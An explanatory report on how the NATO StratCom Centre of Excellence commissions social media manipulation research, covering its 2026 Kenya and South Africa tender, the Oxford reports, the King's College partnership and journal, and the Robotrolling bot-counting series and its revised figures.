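# How the NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence Works with Universities and Analytics Firms on Social Media Research

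## What the Centre is and how it commissions research

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (the Centre) is an international military organisation in Riga, Latvia. It does research, helps write doctrine and trains people in strategic communications, which covers how governments and armed forces explain themselves to the public and how their opponents try to mislead it. Part of its research deals with manipulation on social media, such as fake accounts, automated posting and bought likes. Its own staff do some of this work, as do university researchers and private analytics firms, whose arrangements with the Centre vary by project.

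According to its website, the Centre (NATO StratCom COE) began work in January 2014. Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom signed the founding memorandums on 1 July, and NATO accredited the Centre on 1 September. The Netherlands and Finland joined in 2016, Sweden in 2017, Canada in 2018, Slovakia in 2019, Denmark and the United States in 2020, and Hungary in 2021. According to NATO StratCom COE's *About us*, Spain has since joined, bringing the total to sixteen states, and France, Australia, Greece and Norway are in the process of joining. According to European Sources Online's *NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE)* (2017), the Centre's activities for 2015 already included a study of social media as a weapon in hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with other kinds of pressure.

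Despite its name, the Centre is outside the NATO Command Structure, the chain of headquarters through which the alliance directs its forces, and it answers to no other NATO body. There are thirty such centres, each with its own subject. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that coordinates them, describes them in its *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) as having "one foot within NATO" and one outside. NATO cannot order a centre to do anything, but it can request support, which the centre should put ahead of other work if its steering committee agrees and it has the people and money. The sponsoring states cover the running costs, and common NATO funding is an exception.

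The Steering Committee of the Riga Centre approves its programme of work and budget. Each participating country has one vote, and an official of the Latvian defence ministry currently chairs the committee. The governments that finance the Centre therefore also approve what it studies, before any university or firm is involved. The American role may shrink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that the Pentagon planned to reduce its participation in the 30 centres by not replacing staff as their postings end, which could take years.

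The Centre's reports carry a disclaimer. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili's *The NextGen Information Environment* (2026), for example, states on its imprint page that it does not represent the opinions or policies of NATO or of the Centre itself. The findings belong to the named authors, so it would be inaccurate to cite such a report with "NATO found" or "the Centre believes". But the Centre publishes the text and keeps the rights to it, and the disclaimer doesn't show how much the Centre influenced what the authors wrote.

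### Accounts, engagement and data

A *bot* is a social media account whose activity is mainly automated, whether or not it pretends to be a person. For example, an account that automatically posts weather warnings is a harmless bot. A *troll account* is an anonymous or fake account that a person runs, often in coordination with others. *Inauthentic engagement* means likes, comments, shares, views or follows that come from fake or hired accounts.

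Even the Centre's own papers use "bot" in different ways. A method annex to NATO StratCom COE's *Invitation to Tender for Research on Russian and Chinese Information Operations* (2026) defines bot networks as automated or semi-automated programs that amplify an existing message. This definition depends on purpose as well as automation, so it would exclude the weather account. Two counts of "bots" may therefore differ because they use different definitions.

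Anyone who does the counting needs data from the platforms. An *API* is an interface through which outside programs can request a platform's data, on terms the platform sets. *Scraping* means collecting data automatically from web pages without the API. *The Ethics of Outsourcing Information Conflict* (Pamment and Ahonen, 2023) shows with several cases that the choice between them affects researchers' independence. In 2018, Facebook banned Netvizz, a research tool from Amsterdam that hundreds of academics used. Many of the outside organisations that report on influence campaigns just before a platform deletes them have signed non-disclosure agreements, and in return for limited data they keep to a scope agreed with the platform. Scraping makes researchers less dependent on the platform, but it collects only what a page displays and may breach the platform's terms of service.

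### Four arrangements

The Centre's staff write some of its research, within the programme that the Steering Committee has approved. The Centre commissions other reports from academics and other outside experts. Pamment and Ahonen, for example, wrote their report as outside authors, while a project manager oversaw it and the Centre published it. The Centre also has standing academic cooperation, as with King's College London, which continues across projects and need not result in any single report. Finally, it pays contractors to deliver data, a service or a whole study to a written specification. These contractors include Trementum and Cyabra, which worked on its experiments with bought engagement.

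The boundaries between these arrangements are loose. The Centre has invited outside bids for work on its own monitoring series, the Virtual Manipulation Brief, and its 2026 tender was open to companies, civil society organisations and individuals. It may be more useful to distinguish the arrangements by what happens when a researcher disagrees with the Centre. A staff analyst answers to an employer, and a contractor is paid to meet a specification. An academic with a university salary can more easily withdraw and publish elsewhere, unless the agreement forbids it. Many of those agreements are not public.

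The Centre's AI Laboratory is too new for its role in commissioning research to be clear. It was still under development in October 2025, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Shaping the Future of Strategic Communications in NATO* (2025). By early February 2026 the Centre had launched it and was recruiting, as Seldon reported in *NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence Launches New AI Laboratory*. The Centre's page on the laboratory describes work with academia, industry and defence operators on simulated information environments, simulated audiences for training, election safety, forecasting tools for policymakers and AI agents, but names no university or firm. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, not the Centre, awarded the contract for monitoring the information environment that Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI announced in ADS Advance's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI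 to deliver advanced IEAC to NATO* (2026).

### The Kenya and South Africa tender

On 29 April 2026 the Centre issued an invitation to tender, a public document in which a buyer describes work and asks suppliers to bid, for research on Russian and Chinese information operations in Kenya and South Africa. The document gives unusual detail about who controls what. The contractor has to check whether the narratives and target audiences from an earlier Centre study, which drew on five country cases from 2023, still hold. It also has to gauge current opinion from polls, public sources or scraped posts, carry out audience research, and recommend how Western countries could change perceptions. The report can be up to 10,000 words long. Bids closed on 31 May. If the Centre awarded the contract and kept to its timetable, a first draft is due on 6 January 2027 and the final report on 26 February.

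| Stage | The Centre | The contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Writes them, with emphasis on the war in Ukraine and on NATO | Recommends which narratives deserve further study |
| Method | Reviews and approves it before the work starts | Refines the method of 2023 |
| Social media data | May supply scraped data free of charge | Specifies networks, dates, volume, and accounts or keywords; quotes a price for outside data in case the Centre cannot deliver |
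| Drafts | Reviews them, may ask to see chapters, edits the English | Incorporates the Centre's feedback |
| Raw data | Receives it with the first draft, and data sets with the final report | Hands it over |
| Publication | Publishes on its website, possibly also in print | Briefs officials and civil society if asked |
| Award | Judges "best value" on price, quality of service, experience and compliance | Submits up to seven pages, a budget and evidence of recent work |

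The questions probably shape the result more than anything further down the table. NATO StratCom COE states that the aim "is not to establish causality or test effectiveness", but it also asks for recommendations on how to change perceptions that favour Russian or Chinese "false narratives". The Centre is candid about this limit, and the contractor does not have to answer a question that a desk study and some interviews could not settle. However, the limit leaves the recommendations weakly supported. Advice that a certain Western message would shift opinion in Nairobi is also a causal claim, and the expert interviews and round tables that the Centre suggests would not test it. The report also could not show that a Russian campaign had worked, even if its themes proved popular, because people may hold the same views for reasons unrelated to Moscow.

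Using the word "false" also prejudges something that researchers might have wanted to examine. In 2023 the theme for South Africa was the country's place in a multipolar world, and the theme for Kenya was traditional values and moral decay. Much of what people say about either theme is opinion, which cannot be false in the way an invented news story can.

The Centre wants bidders to refine the 2023 approach rather than start afresh, and the annex sets out the limits of that approach. The researchers held about five interviews per country, largely in English, and relied on translation software for social media posts. They could not see into WhatsApp or Telegram, where earlier research suggested that much of the disinformation in these countries travelled, and they lacked the resources to answer all their questions. They also prioritised themes where they expected the most Russian activity,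 which is a sensible way to find examples but makes it hard to tell how common they are.

The 2023 team sorted posts by views, shares, comments and likes, and filtered out those with too little engagement. Its account of the data collection describes no step for removing inauthentic engagement from those totals, so bought likes would have moved a post up the list. This weakness bears directly on the Centre's other work. The new terms could fix some of the study's other faults, since the Centre encourages bidders to take on local partners and suggests monitoring tools that work in local languages.

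Approving the method in advance makes it harder for a researcher to try several analyses and keep the most striking one, and it helps keep the two country studies comparable. It also gives the Centre a veto, which it could use against a design to test whether the narratives matter at all. Experts who review drafts catch mistakes, but the contractor has to incorporate their feedback, and the tender does not distinguish between correcting a fact and softening a conclusion. It also has no rule for what happens if the Centre dislikes the result and decides not to publish.

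The handover of raw data is easier to defend, because staff can rerun the analysis and find errors. Outsiders benefit only if the Centre releases the data, which it does not promise to do. Free scraping helps small bidders who could not afford a commercial supplier. However, the search is limited to certain accounts or keywords. In this case the contractor at least proposes them, but the findings will miss any narrative that nobody thought to include.

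The Centre scores bids on four criteria but gives no weights for them. The criteria include experience of similar projects, which favours organisations that already work in this way, and compliance with the requirements, although bidders may propose deviations if they flag them clearly. Independence from the funder is not a criterion. The Centre may reject a bid as abnormally low, change the scope after the bids are in, and announce the winner without an explanation.

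These terms come from one tender, and the contract itself was still to be negotiated with the winner. Academics commissioned to write reports may have had much more freedom, or a tighter brief.

### What funders owe the people they pay

Researchers who do such work also face risks. Pamment and Ahonen, writing for governments that fund others to counter disinformation, assume that a hostile state will probably treat the recipients as fair targets. In 2018 hackers with probable links to the Russian state stole and leaked papers from the Integrity Initiative, a civil society network that the British government had backed with more than £2 million. In 2020 a cyberattack took down the website of EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels NGO, which said that only American organisations helped it.

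Pamment and Ahonen argue that funders' duties begin before the work does. Funder and partner should reach a common view of the risks from hostile legal and regulatory action, platform policies, cyberattacks, political smears and harassment. They should also agree who watches for threats, who pays to investigate a cyberattack, who deals with the platforms during a harassment campaign, when the funder will support the partner in court, and how far the partner can stay anonymous. In their view, projects likely to provoke retaliation deserve more support. Governments have a greater duty to those they fund directly than to subcontractors, though sometimes a security "umbrella" over a whole project may be right. Pamment and Ahonen also want more thought about public disclosure, because opponents have often used claims about secret dealings.

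Most of this applies to universities and firms as well as to civil society groups. Pamment and Ahonen count researchers as "outsourced" wherever a government tasks them directly, and they name the private sector in their recommendation on risk assessment. Universities also have their own vulnerabilities. After the Russia scholar Martin Kragh published a study of Russian influence in Sweden in 2017, opponents reported him to his university's ethics board. A researcher at an American public university has described freedom of information requests that would take years to answer. Firms face much the same questions about cyberattacks, court costs and subcontractors as NGOs do. Two of the duties are narrower. The advice on international standards and codes of ethics is addressed to fact-checkers and NGOs, and the demand that agreements consider the partner's best interests refers to civil society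 partners. One could defend the difference on the ground that a company can price risk into its bid, while a lone subcontractor usually can't.

The Centre is not a government, but governments finance and direct it, so these duties should arguably apply to it too. Its 2026 tender does little to meet them. The Centre encourages the contractor to work with experts and NGOs in the countries under study, but the terms do not make anyone responsible for dealing with cyberattacks, harassment or legal claims, though the contract may. The protection in the annex is for interviewees. Several people who spoke to the 2023 team asked to remain anonymous, and the researchers agreed to respect that.

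## The Oxford reports and the King's College London partnership

In November 2018 the Centre published a series of reports called *Countering the Malicious Use of Social Media*. Two came from researchers in Oxford, one on how governments were responding to manipulation and one on how the platforms were. A third, with the firm Singularex, covered the trade in inauthentic engagement. The Oxford reports shared a project manager, Sebastian Bay, and one author, Samantha Bradshaw, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. The report on platforms still refers to the one on governments as "Chapter 6", so the two were probably planned as parts of a single volume.

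### What governments did

Bradshaw, Neudert and Howard (2018), of the University of Oxford's Internet Institute, compiled an inventory of laws and other official measures in *Government Responses to Malicious Use of Social Media*. They searched for the name of each of the 100 countries with the most internet users in 2016, together with terms for manipulation, such as "fake news", "political bots" and "disinformation", and for legislation, such as "law", "bill" and "regulation". They drafted a short case study for each country where they found such measures. Experts on each country then checked the draft and added information from bills and news in other languages.

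The search produced 43 cases, one per country, which the authors last updated in October 2018. They sorted the measures by target.

| Target | Types of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Duties to remove content, transparency about advertising, data protection | Laws or bills in Germany, Brazil and South Korea that threaten platforms with fines |
| Offenders | Criminal penalties, wider definitions of illegal content | An Irish bill against malicious amplification by bots |
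| Government capacity | Inquiries, security units, monitoring | Italy's portal for reporting fake news to the police |
| Citizens, civil society and media | Media literacy, accreditation of journalists | Croatia's funding for media literacy |

The count of 43 covers more than laws in force. The inventory includes draft bills that India, Israel and the Philippines had dropped and a Malaysian law listed as repealed. Austria's entry is a court ruling, and Nigeria's is a media literacy campaign. The authors also applied their criteria loosely. They meant to cover only responses to alleged foreign interference in elections, and they left out Ghana and Gambia, whose laws on digital misinformation were older. But they included Uganda's tax of 200 shillings a day (about €0.05) on using social media, which the government introduced to raise revenue and limit "gossip". The count shows how widely governments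 reacted after 2016, but it is a poor basis for comparing countries.

Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that many of the measures were fragmentary and heavy-handed. Most governments had tried to regulate online speech or had made platforms delete content with little oversight, although harmful content was only a symptom of deeper problems. They wanted policymakers to work on algorithmic transparency, digital advertising and data privacy instead. They also warned that authoritarian governments were using democratic content laws to justify their own censorship, citing an article in which Reporters Without Borders called a Russian bill a copy of Germany's law. This supports the claim that such governments borrow the wording and justification, but an inventory of measures can't show that they would have censored less without the German example.

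Oxford reissued the report in January 2019 as Working Paper 2019.2, Bradshaw, Neudert and Howard's *Government Responses to Malicious Use of Social Media* (2019). The project credits the Centre's series on its page for this edition, and the copy on its website carries the Centre's imprint and copyright notice. Citing the two versions as separate studies would therefore count the same evidence twice.

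### What the platforms announced

The second report, *Industry Responses to the Malicious Use of Social Media* (Taylor, Walsh and Bradshaw, 2018), lists Emily Taylor as chief executive of Oxford Information Labs and Stacie Walsh as a consultant there. Only Bradshaw worked at the university. Oxford Information Labs is a private firm, separate from the Oxford Internet Institute. On its own page for the report (Oxford Information Labs, 2018), the firm calls it "A NATO Stratcom paper", although the imprint carries the Centre's usual disclaimer.

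The authors collected 125 announcements that Facebook, Google and Twitter made between November 2016 and September 2018 and sorted them into ten categories. An announcement could fall into more than one category. The table gives each company's count for six of the categories, along with that count as a share of the company's announcements.

| Measure announced | Facebook (80) | Google (26) | Twitter (19) |
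|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing rules | 42 (53%) | 6 (23%) | 16 (84%) |
| Partnerships and research | 28 (35%) | 19 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Changes to algorithms, use of AI | 28 (35%) | 17 (65%) | 8 (42%) |
| More transparency | 31 (39%) | 11 (42%) | 9 (47%) |
| Human content moderation | 23 (29%) | 3 (12%) | 4 (21%) |
| Support for journalism | 8 (10%) | 15 (58%) | 1 (5%) |

Taylor and colleagues contrast Facebook, which was active in all ten categories, with Google and Twitter, which they thought presented themselves as neutral conduits. Their counts only partly support this contrast, because all three companies appear in every category at least once and Facebook published far more announcements than the others. Twitter mentioned human moderation in 21% of its announcements and Facebook in 29%, a small gap given that Twitter made only 19 announcements.

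The authors then compared the announcements with the companies' terms of service, community rules and privacy policies, and found almost no relevant changes. Facebook added some new language in May 2018, including a policy of showing "false news" to fewer people rather than removing it. Twitter relied on its existing rules against spam to remove bots. The biggest revisions came that same month, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The authors concluded that the platforms already had adequate rules but had failed to enforce them. That is plausible, since the terms were broad enough to cover almost anything. However, a platform may also fail to enforce a rule because it cannot find the accounts that break it, and public documents do not show whether that was the reason here.

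Companies also choose what to announce. The report repeats Facebook's statement that it acted against 30,000 fake accounts before the 2017 French presidential election. The authors had no means of checking this figure or finding out how many fake accounts remained.

### Data and money

The government report is based on laws, bills and news articles, and the industry report on company blogs, published policies and selected news. Neither depended on data from a platform's API or on bot-detection software, so both avoided a problem that affected much other research in 2018, when Facebook restricted outside access to its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data on millions of users was used in political campaigning. Anyone can repeat most of the work from public documents. However, readers cannot learn from either report whether any law or company measure reduced manipulation.

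The Oxford team belonged to the Computational Propaganda Project, now called DemTech. DemTech's *Funding Partners* page lists awards made between 2015 and 2021. The funders include the European Research Council, foundations such as Ford, Hewlett and Luminate, and Microsoft, which donated $210,000 in 2018. The page lists no payment from the Centre or from NATO. The authors may still have been paid, because the page covers grants and donations and might leave out a small fee for a single report. It also doesn't cover Oxford Information Labs, which would have had its own arrangement. Neither report contains a funding statement.

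### Joint work with King's

The cooperation with King's College London is broader and has lasted longer, but less of it concerns social media data. The Centre's counterpart is the King's Centre for Strategic Communications (KCSC), part of the Department of War Studies. The university dates a "successful and long-lasting partnership" to 2015 in its description of a public event, the Department of War Studies' *Fake News* (2018). The Centre has also called it a partnership, so the word is accurate here, though not for the Oxford reports.

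The first joint conference took place at King's on 8 March, almost certainly in 2017. Academics from King's made up the first panel, and NATO officials spoke later in the day. NATO StratCom COE quoted its director, Jānis Sārts, as saying that KCSC would meet "real life operational challenges" and the Centre would benefit from academic expertise.

Much of the later work involved students. *Fake News: A Roadmap*, which the partners presented in February 2018, was a book by fifteen authors from the master's programme in strategic communications at King's. Two of them, Jente Althuis and Leonie Haiden, also edited it. The partners also ran a Summer Academy in Riga. In 2019 students attended the Centre's annual conference there and worked in teams on an applied research project. King's College London's *NATO's new generation* (2019) promised that NATO, presumably meaning the Centre, would publish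 the results.

The director of KCSC, Neville Bolt, had several other roles at the Centre. According to his University of Tokyo profile (Tokyo College, *Neville BOLT*), he edited its journal from 2016, became chief academic adviser to its working group on terminology in 2017, and co-edited its publications on terms in 2019 and 2020.

### The journal and its editor

The Centre publishes *Defence Strategic Communications*, a free, peer-reviewed journal funded by the Centre's sponsoring states. SLDinfo's *Focusing on Information Warfare* (2016) reported that Steve Tatham headed the editorial board for the first issue. Bolt later took over. The Centre's undated journal policy page gives Bolt's affiliation as King's and names fourteen board members. Seven of them, including Althuis and Haiden, also had posts or fellowships at King's. King's staff and associates therefore had a large part in running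 the journal, but King's did not own it.

A manuscript goes first to the editor-in-chief, who decides within 20 days whether to send it for review. Two reviewers then read it without knowing who wrote it, and the author does not learn who they are. If their reviews differ significantly, a third reviewer reads it, and the editor may call in a fourth. "The Editor-in-Chief or the Managing Editor" makes the final decision. In 2024 the managing editor was Jānis Karlsbergs, the Centre's policy and publications manager, so under these rules an employee of the sponsor could accept or reject an article. If an author appeals, the Centre appoints a board of three to five people to consider the case.

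Authors also assign their economic copyright to the Centre and must promise not to use their remaining personal rights in ways that might harm its interests. They are fully liable for the content, and the journal prints the same kind of disclaimer as the Centre's reports. Most academic publishers also take copyright and disclaim authors' opinions, but most are not funded by defence ministries with an interest in the subject.

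The label "peer-reviewed" may cover less of the journal than readers expect. According to its contents list, the Spring 2025 issue of NATO StratCom COE's *Defence Strategic Communications* consists of a foreword and a long essay by Bolt, plus eight review essays, three of them by people listed on the board in the 2026 issue. The journal's policy applies peer review to essays as well as research articles, but the contents list does not show which pieces were reviewed. An editor with a conflict of interest has to step aside. If Bolt did so for his own essay, the decision would have fallen to the Centre's managing editor.

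In July 2024 the Centre put the editor's job out to tender. Its *Invitation to Tender for the Position of the Editor-in-Chief* (NATO StratCom COE, 2024) offered a five-year contract for ten volumes and asked for someone with at least the rank of professor at one of the world's top 100 universities. Bidders had to submit a budget, and the Centre would judge them partly on price. The Centre gave the editor "ultimate responsibility for the content of the journal", but also described the editor as "an integral member" of its own team. It expected the winner to help it form research partnerships with their own university.

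Under these terms, the Centre controls the post and could have given it to someone from any qualifying university. The editor has real authority over individual articles, but an editor who wants another five years has a reason to stay on good terms with the Centre. The tender includes no protection against dismissal, though the contract might. Bolt was still editor in spring 2026. He may have won the tender, or the Centre may have kept him on under another arrangement.

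### Whether the partnership is still active

The public record for 2025 and 2026 shows continuing ties between the people involved, but no current joint programme with King's. NATO StratCom COE's conference programme, *RSD 2024 digital brochure* (2024), still listed Bolt as director of KCSC. By then he had also founded the Sympodium Institute for Strategic Communications, which ADS's *Sympodium Strategic Communications Ltd* lists as a company providing professional services. In 2025 the Centre and Sympodium convened four research meetings on future information technology in Cambridge, Oxford and Riga. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili thank three Cambridge and Oxford colleges for their support and do not name King's as a partner.

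The journal has changed in a similar way. NATO StratCom COE's *Defence Strategic Communications* (2026) lists Bolt as editor without an affiliation, but six of the seven board members with earlier links to King's remain. Neither side appears to have announced an end to the partnership. It dates from 2015 and is well documented up to 2019, but the Sympodium meetings should not be counted as work by King's.

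### Outside expertise and the choice of subject

Academic cooperation gave the Centre knowledge that it would have struggled to gather itself, since the Oxford team could consult experts on dozens of countries. The team also reached conclusions that its sponsors may not have liked. It warned that laws on removing content could lead to "collateral censorship" in democracies, and listed Germany, a founding member of the Centre, among the countries with such laws. It also argued that many threats to democracy come from within, and complained that nobody could see how political parties used social media to advertise to voters. If the Centre had edited conclusions to suit its members, it would probably have changed these.

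The choice of subject is harder to defend, because there is less to examine. Both Oxford reports cover how governments and companies responded to manipulation. Neither investigates whether the same governments also manipulated opinion online, although Bradshaw and colleagues note that military and security operations in this field are opaque. Without a published brief, outsiders cannot tell whether the Centre set that limit or the authors thought it sensible for a short paper.

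The student projects offered the weakest protection against a sponsor's influence. One participant in the 2019 academy told King's that he had made contacts there who could help him start a career in diplomacy or defence. Such contacts are a good reason to run the programme, but they also give students a reason to avoid criticising the hosts.

Scholars propose their own topics for journal articles, so the Centre influences the journal mainly by having defined the field and by appointing the editor. This leaves room for criticism. In his foreword to the Spring 2026 issue, Bolt wrote that NATO's "narrative imagination is sadly constrained" by its focus on a confrontation between democracy and autocracy. He also defined strategic communications as rooted in the values of liberal democracy, so his criticism came from someone who shares the alliance's aims. A scholar who regards the whole field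 as a polite name for propaganda could also submit an article, but the editor would decide whether to send it to reviewers.

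## Counting bots in conversations about NATO

In 2017 the Centre launched *Robotrolling*, a short quarterly report on how much of the Twitter conversation about NATO in the Baltic states and Poland came from bots. The Centre's own staff produced it, unlike the Oxford reports. Rolf Fredheim, who wrote or co-wrote the issues, was Principal Scientist in the Centre's Technical and Scientific Development Branch, according to the Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Researcher Profile*. He now runs a data science consultancy, Markolo Research. The series reached its eighteenth issue in 2022 and was then replaced by the Virtual Manipulation Brief, for which the Centre used outside suppliers.

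### From keywords to a percentage

Fredheim collected tweets that named NATO together with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland. He excluded retweets and divided the rest into English and Russian. An algorithm then classified the accounts, and for each language he calculated the percentage of active accounts that were bots and the percentage of messages posted by bots. The percentage of messages is higher throughout the series because bots posted more per account than people did.

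The choice of keywords probably raised both figures. A tweet that names NATO and Estonia is often a news headline, and the simplest bots copy headlines. Someone in Tartu complaining about low-flying jets might not mention NATO. The summary of NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017. Issue 1* (2017) suggests that the results "may be indicative of Twitter as a whole", but it is safer to rely on the report's warning that the sample does not perfectly represent Twitter.

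Fredheim described the algorithm as a machine-learning approach, and a later reference to accounts with a "bot likelihood" above 99% implies that it gives each account a probability. The issues don't list the features it uses, the accounts it was trained on or its error rate. They refer readers to an online FAQ for the method, and in 2017 that FAQ was three pages long. An outsider could not rebuild the algorithm from the issues or find out from them why it had flagged a particular account.

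NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling FAQ* (2017) defines "bot-like activity" as anything a computer could have done, even if a person was copying and pasting by hand. The Centre was mainly interested in fake identities, and argued that a fake account deceives people whether a person or a program runs it. But the definition covers more than accounts whose activity is mainly automated, and could include someone who pastes headlines all day under their own name. The FAQ also warns that it may be impossible to tell human operators from algorithms. From 2018 the *Robotrolling* series nevertheless reported bots and anonymous human accounts as separate categories.

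### Spam and politics

The first issue covered March to August 2017 and about 32,000 tweets from 11,600 users. A third of the tweets and a quarter of the users were Russian-language. Fredheim classed 70% of the Russian-language accounts as bots and attributed 84% of the Russian-language messages to them. For English, the figures were 28% and 46%.

Fredheim wrote that the count of Twitter bots posting about NATO included many media outlets and institutions that automatically post links to their own stories, that he had seen no large coordinated campaign, and that "the vast majority of bot activity is apolitical spam". The most common bots copied headlines from news sites. He added that the Russian state controls most of the country's media, directly or indirectly, so even spam that copies their headlines repeats the official line. That is a fair point about the effect of the messages, but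 it doesn't explain why people ran the accounts.

NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017. Issue 2* (2017) tried to separate political bots from the rest, and estimated that they had produced 5–15% of the messages about NATO troops in Latvia and Estonia. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 84%, because it covers all messages about two countries, while the 84% covers Russian-language messages about all four.

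Fredheim estimated this range from uneven patterns in bot activity, without identifying political bots one by one. He expected ordinary spam to spread evenly across subjects, so he took an excess in a particular period or about a particular country as a sign that somebody had commissioned it. Bots had been more active in March–July than in August–October, and they made up a larger share of the messages about Estonia and Latvia than of those about Poland and Lithuania. He also found spam accounts that might have been for hire.

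His country figures only partly support this reasoning. Between the two issues, Russian-language messages about Estonia fell from about 700 a month to about 130, while those about Poland rose slightly, from about 300 to about 330. This would fit a campaign against Estonia that had ended. However, the bot share fell by 14 percentage points for Poland (from 80% to 66%), which was supposed to show the normal level, and by only 10 for Estonia (from 87% to 77%). British troops had also arrived in Estonia that spring, and NATO held its largest exercises in May and June, which gave headline-copying bots more to copy. The issue contains no calculation that produces either 5% or 15%, so the range is best treated as an informed guess.

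Other findings in the same issue depend less on the classifier, because anyone with the tweets could check them by counting links and reading the articles. Around the time of Zapad, a large Russian military exercise in September 2017, links to the website of the state broadcaster RT made up 16% of all English-language content in the sample. RT and its sister outlet Sputnik wrote repeatedly about "Western hysteria" over the exercise, but only one Russian-language article from a Russian source in the data mentioned Zapad in connection with NATO's presence.

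### Revised figures

The table shows the shares as the Centre first published them. The later rows come from its reports *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 1*, *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 3*, *Robotrolling 2018. Issue 4* and *Robotrolling 2022. Issue 1*.

| Period | Russian: bot accounts | Russian: posts by bots | English: bot accounts | English: posts by bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar–Aug 2017 | 70% (later 56%) | 84% | 28% (later 36%) | 46% |
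| Aug–Oct 2017 | 60% | 70% | 39% | 52% |
| Nov 2017–Jan 2018 | 42% | 55% | 24% | 31% |
| May–Jul 2018 | 36% | 49% | 14% | 19% |
| Aug–Oct 2018 | 30% | 46% | 12% | 17% |
| Aug 2021–Feb 2022 | 14% | 30% | 9% | 12% |

The first correction came within months, in a footnote to the second issue. Fredheim wrote that he had under-reported English-language automation, and he raised the share of accounts counted as bots in the previous six months from 28% to 36%. About 700 more of the roughly 8,700 English-language users therefore counted as bots. The headline figure rose 11 percentage points between the two issues, from 28% to 39%, but 8 of those points came from the new estimate.

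The Russian-language figure changed much later, and in the opposite direction. In the third issue of 2020, NATO StratCom COE reported that a revised algorithm classified 56% of Russian-language accounts in the first half of 2017 as automated. As an illustration, if a quarter of the 11,600 users wrote in Russian, there were about 2,900 of them. About 2,030 would be bots at 70% and about 1,620 at 56%, so roughly 400 accounts would have changed category. The true number could be higher if some accounts also changed from human to bot, and the first issue's data ran to the end of August, so the two periods differ slightly. The first issue's average of 4.7 tweets per Russian-language user would imply only about 2,300 users and 320 changes.

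The 56% is a share of accounts, although it has also appeared in print as a share of posts. The Centre did not publish a revised share of posts alongside it, so the only such figure for early 2017 is the old 84%, which came from an algorithm the Centre has since changed.

The revised 56% is also lower than the 60% first published for August–October 2017, when the Centre believed that bot activity was falling. Comparing the two figures would suggest that it was rising. Only rerunning the same version on every quarter would give a reliable trend. The general direction is still probably right, since a fall from 56% to 14% is far larger than either known correction.

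Bots' share of accounts can also fall while their number grows. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the number of English-language bots in the sample almost tripled, to more than 2,000, but their share of accounts fell from 11% to 9% because the total number of users quadrupled.

### Checks against accounts that Twitter removed

To test a classifier, researchers need accounts that someone has independently identified as bots or humans. Twitter supplied something close to this in 2018, when it released a list of accounts it had traced to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory". Twenty-six of them had posted about NATO in the Baltics and Poland. Fredheim and his co-author John Gallacher reported that the algorithm had classed 24 of these as bots, 21 in Russian and three in English, and the other two as anonymous accounts run by humans.

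Fredheim and Gallacher described the 24 accounts as correctly identified, but Twitter's list showed who was behind them, not whether software did the posting. A troll factory employs people, so some of the 24 may have been troll accounts rather than bots. The researchers also accepted the algorithm's classification of the remaining two. Apparently, only classing one of these accounts as a genuine citizen or institution would have counted as an error.

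Because every account on the list was fake, the check also cannot measure false positives, which are genuine accounts that the algorithm wrongly labels as bots. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots and the algorithm finds 92 of them, about the same rate as 24 out of 26. If it also flags 1% of the 900 genuine accounts, the published bot share will be about 10%, which is correct. If it flags 10% of them, the published share will be about 18%, and about half of the flagged accounts will be genuine. The algorithm would score 24 out of 26 in both cases. A better test would be to have people label a random sample of accounts without seeing the algorithm's labels, and to publish how often the labels differed.

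In the last issue of 2018, Fredheim acknowledged part of the problem. He wrote that judgements about bad behaviour are subjective and that readers might disagree with his methods, so he turned to Twitter's own decisions. About 900 users who had posted 2,900 of the tweets between May and October had since disappeared. The algorithm classified most of them as disposable accounts with anonymous human operators rather than bots. Meanwhile, thousands of spam bots were still on the site, many inactive since 2017.

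He took this to mean that Twitter had more work to do, which is plausible. Twitter also removes accounts for abuse, and some users leave by choice, so there is no reason to expect most deleted accounts to be bots. But the result would be much the same if the algorithm had flagged harmless accounts and missed well-disguised bots.

The 2020 figures are ambiguous in the same way. By August 2020, Twitter had deleted only 30% of the accounts that the revised algorithm classed as bots in early 2017, and only 12% of the bots active in 2019. Fredheim and Kristina Van Sant blamed slow enforcement. A network that Twitter removed and made public in June 2020 gave them some support. It had amplified Current Policy, a website that Twitter linked to Russian state-backed propaganda. The network's most active accounts mainly used one automation service, dlvr.it, and many had stayed online until December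 2019. Fredheim and Van Sant recognised many of these accounts from their own data and said that this reinforced the accuracy of the algorithm, but they did not publish a count of hits and misses.

Fredheim also compared his results with a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which used a similar machine-learning approach and estimated that 6–17% of the accounts tweeting about Sweden's 2018 election were automated. He cautioned that the estimates were not directly comparable because the models differed, but still described the Swedish conversation as roughly on a par with the English-language one about NATO. Even a close match would be weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because similar models can produce similar errors.

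### VKontakte as a comparison

By early 2018, bot activity on Twitter was falling quickly. Either Twitter's crackdown was working, or there was less news about NATO for bots to spread. To decide between these explanations, Fredheim looked at VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network that was unlikely to be under the same pressure to remove malicious accounts. If interest in NATO had dropped, posts on VK should have dropped too.

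He collected 73,000 VK posts and 81,000 Russian-language tweets from September 2017 to January 2018, this time including every mention of NATO, not just those that named the four countries. The volume on VK was stable. Tweets from human accounts were also steady, at about 1,750 a week, while tweets from bots declined. NATO StratCom COE concluded that changes on Twitter explained the decline better than the news did.

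This is one of the stronger arguments in the series because the data could have contradicted it, but Fredheim had not yet separated bots from people on VK, so a fall in one group could have cancelled out a rise in the other. The issue also reports about 1,300 VK posts a week, but 73,000 posts over five months would be more than 3,000 a week.

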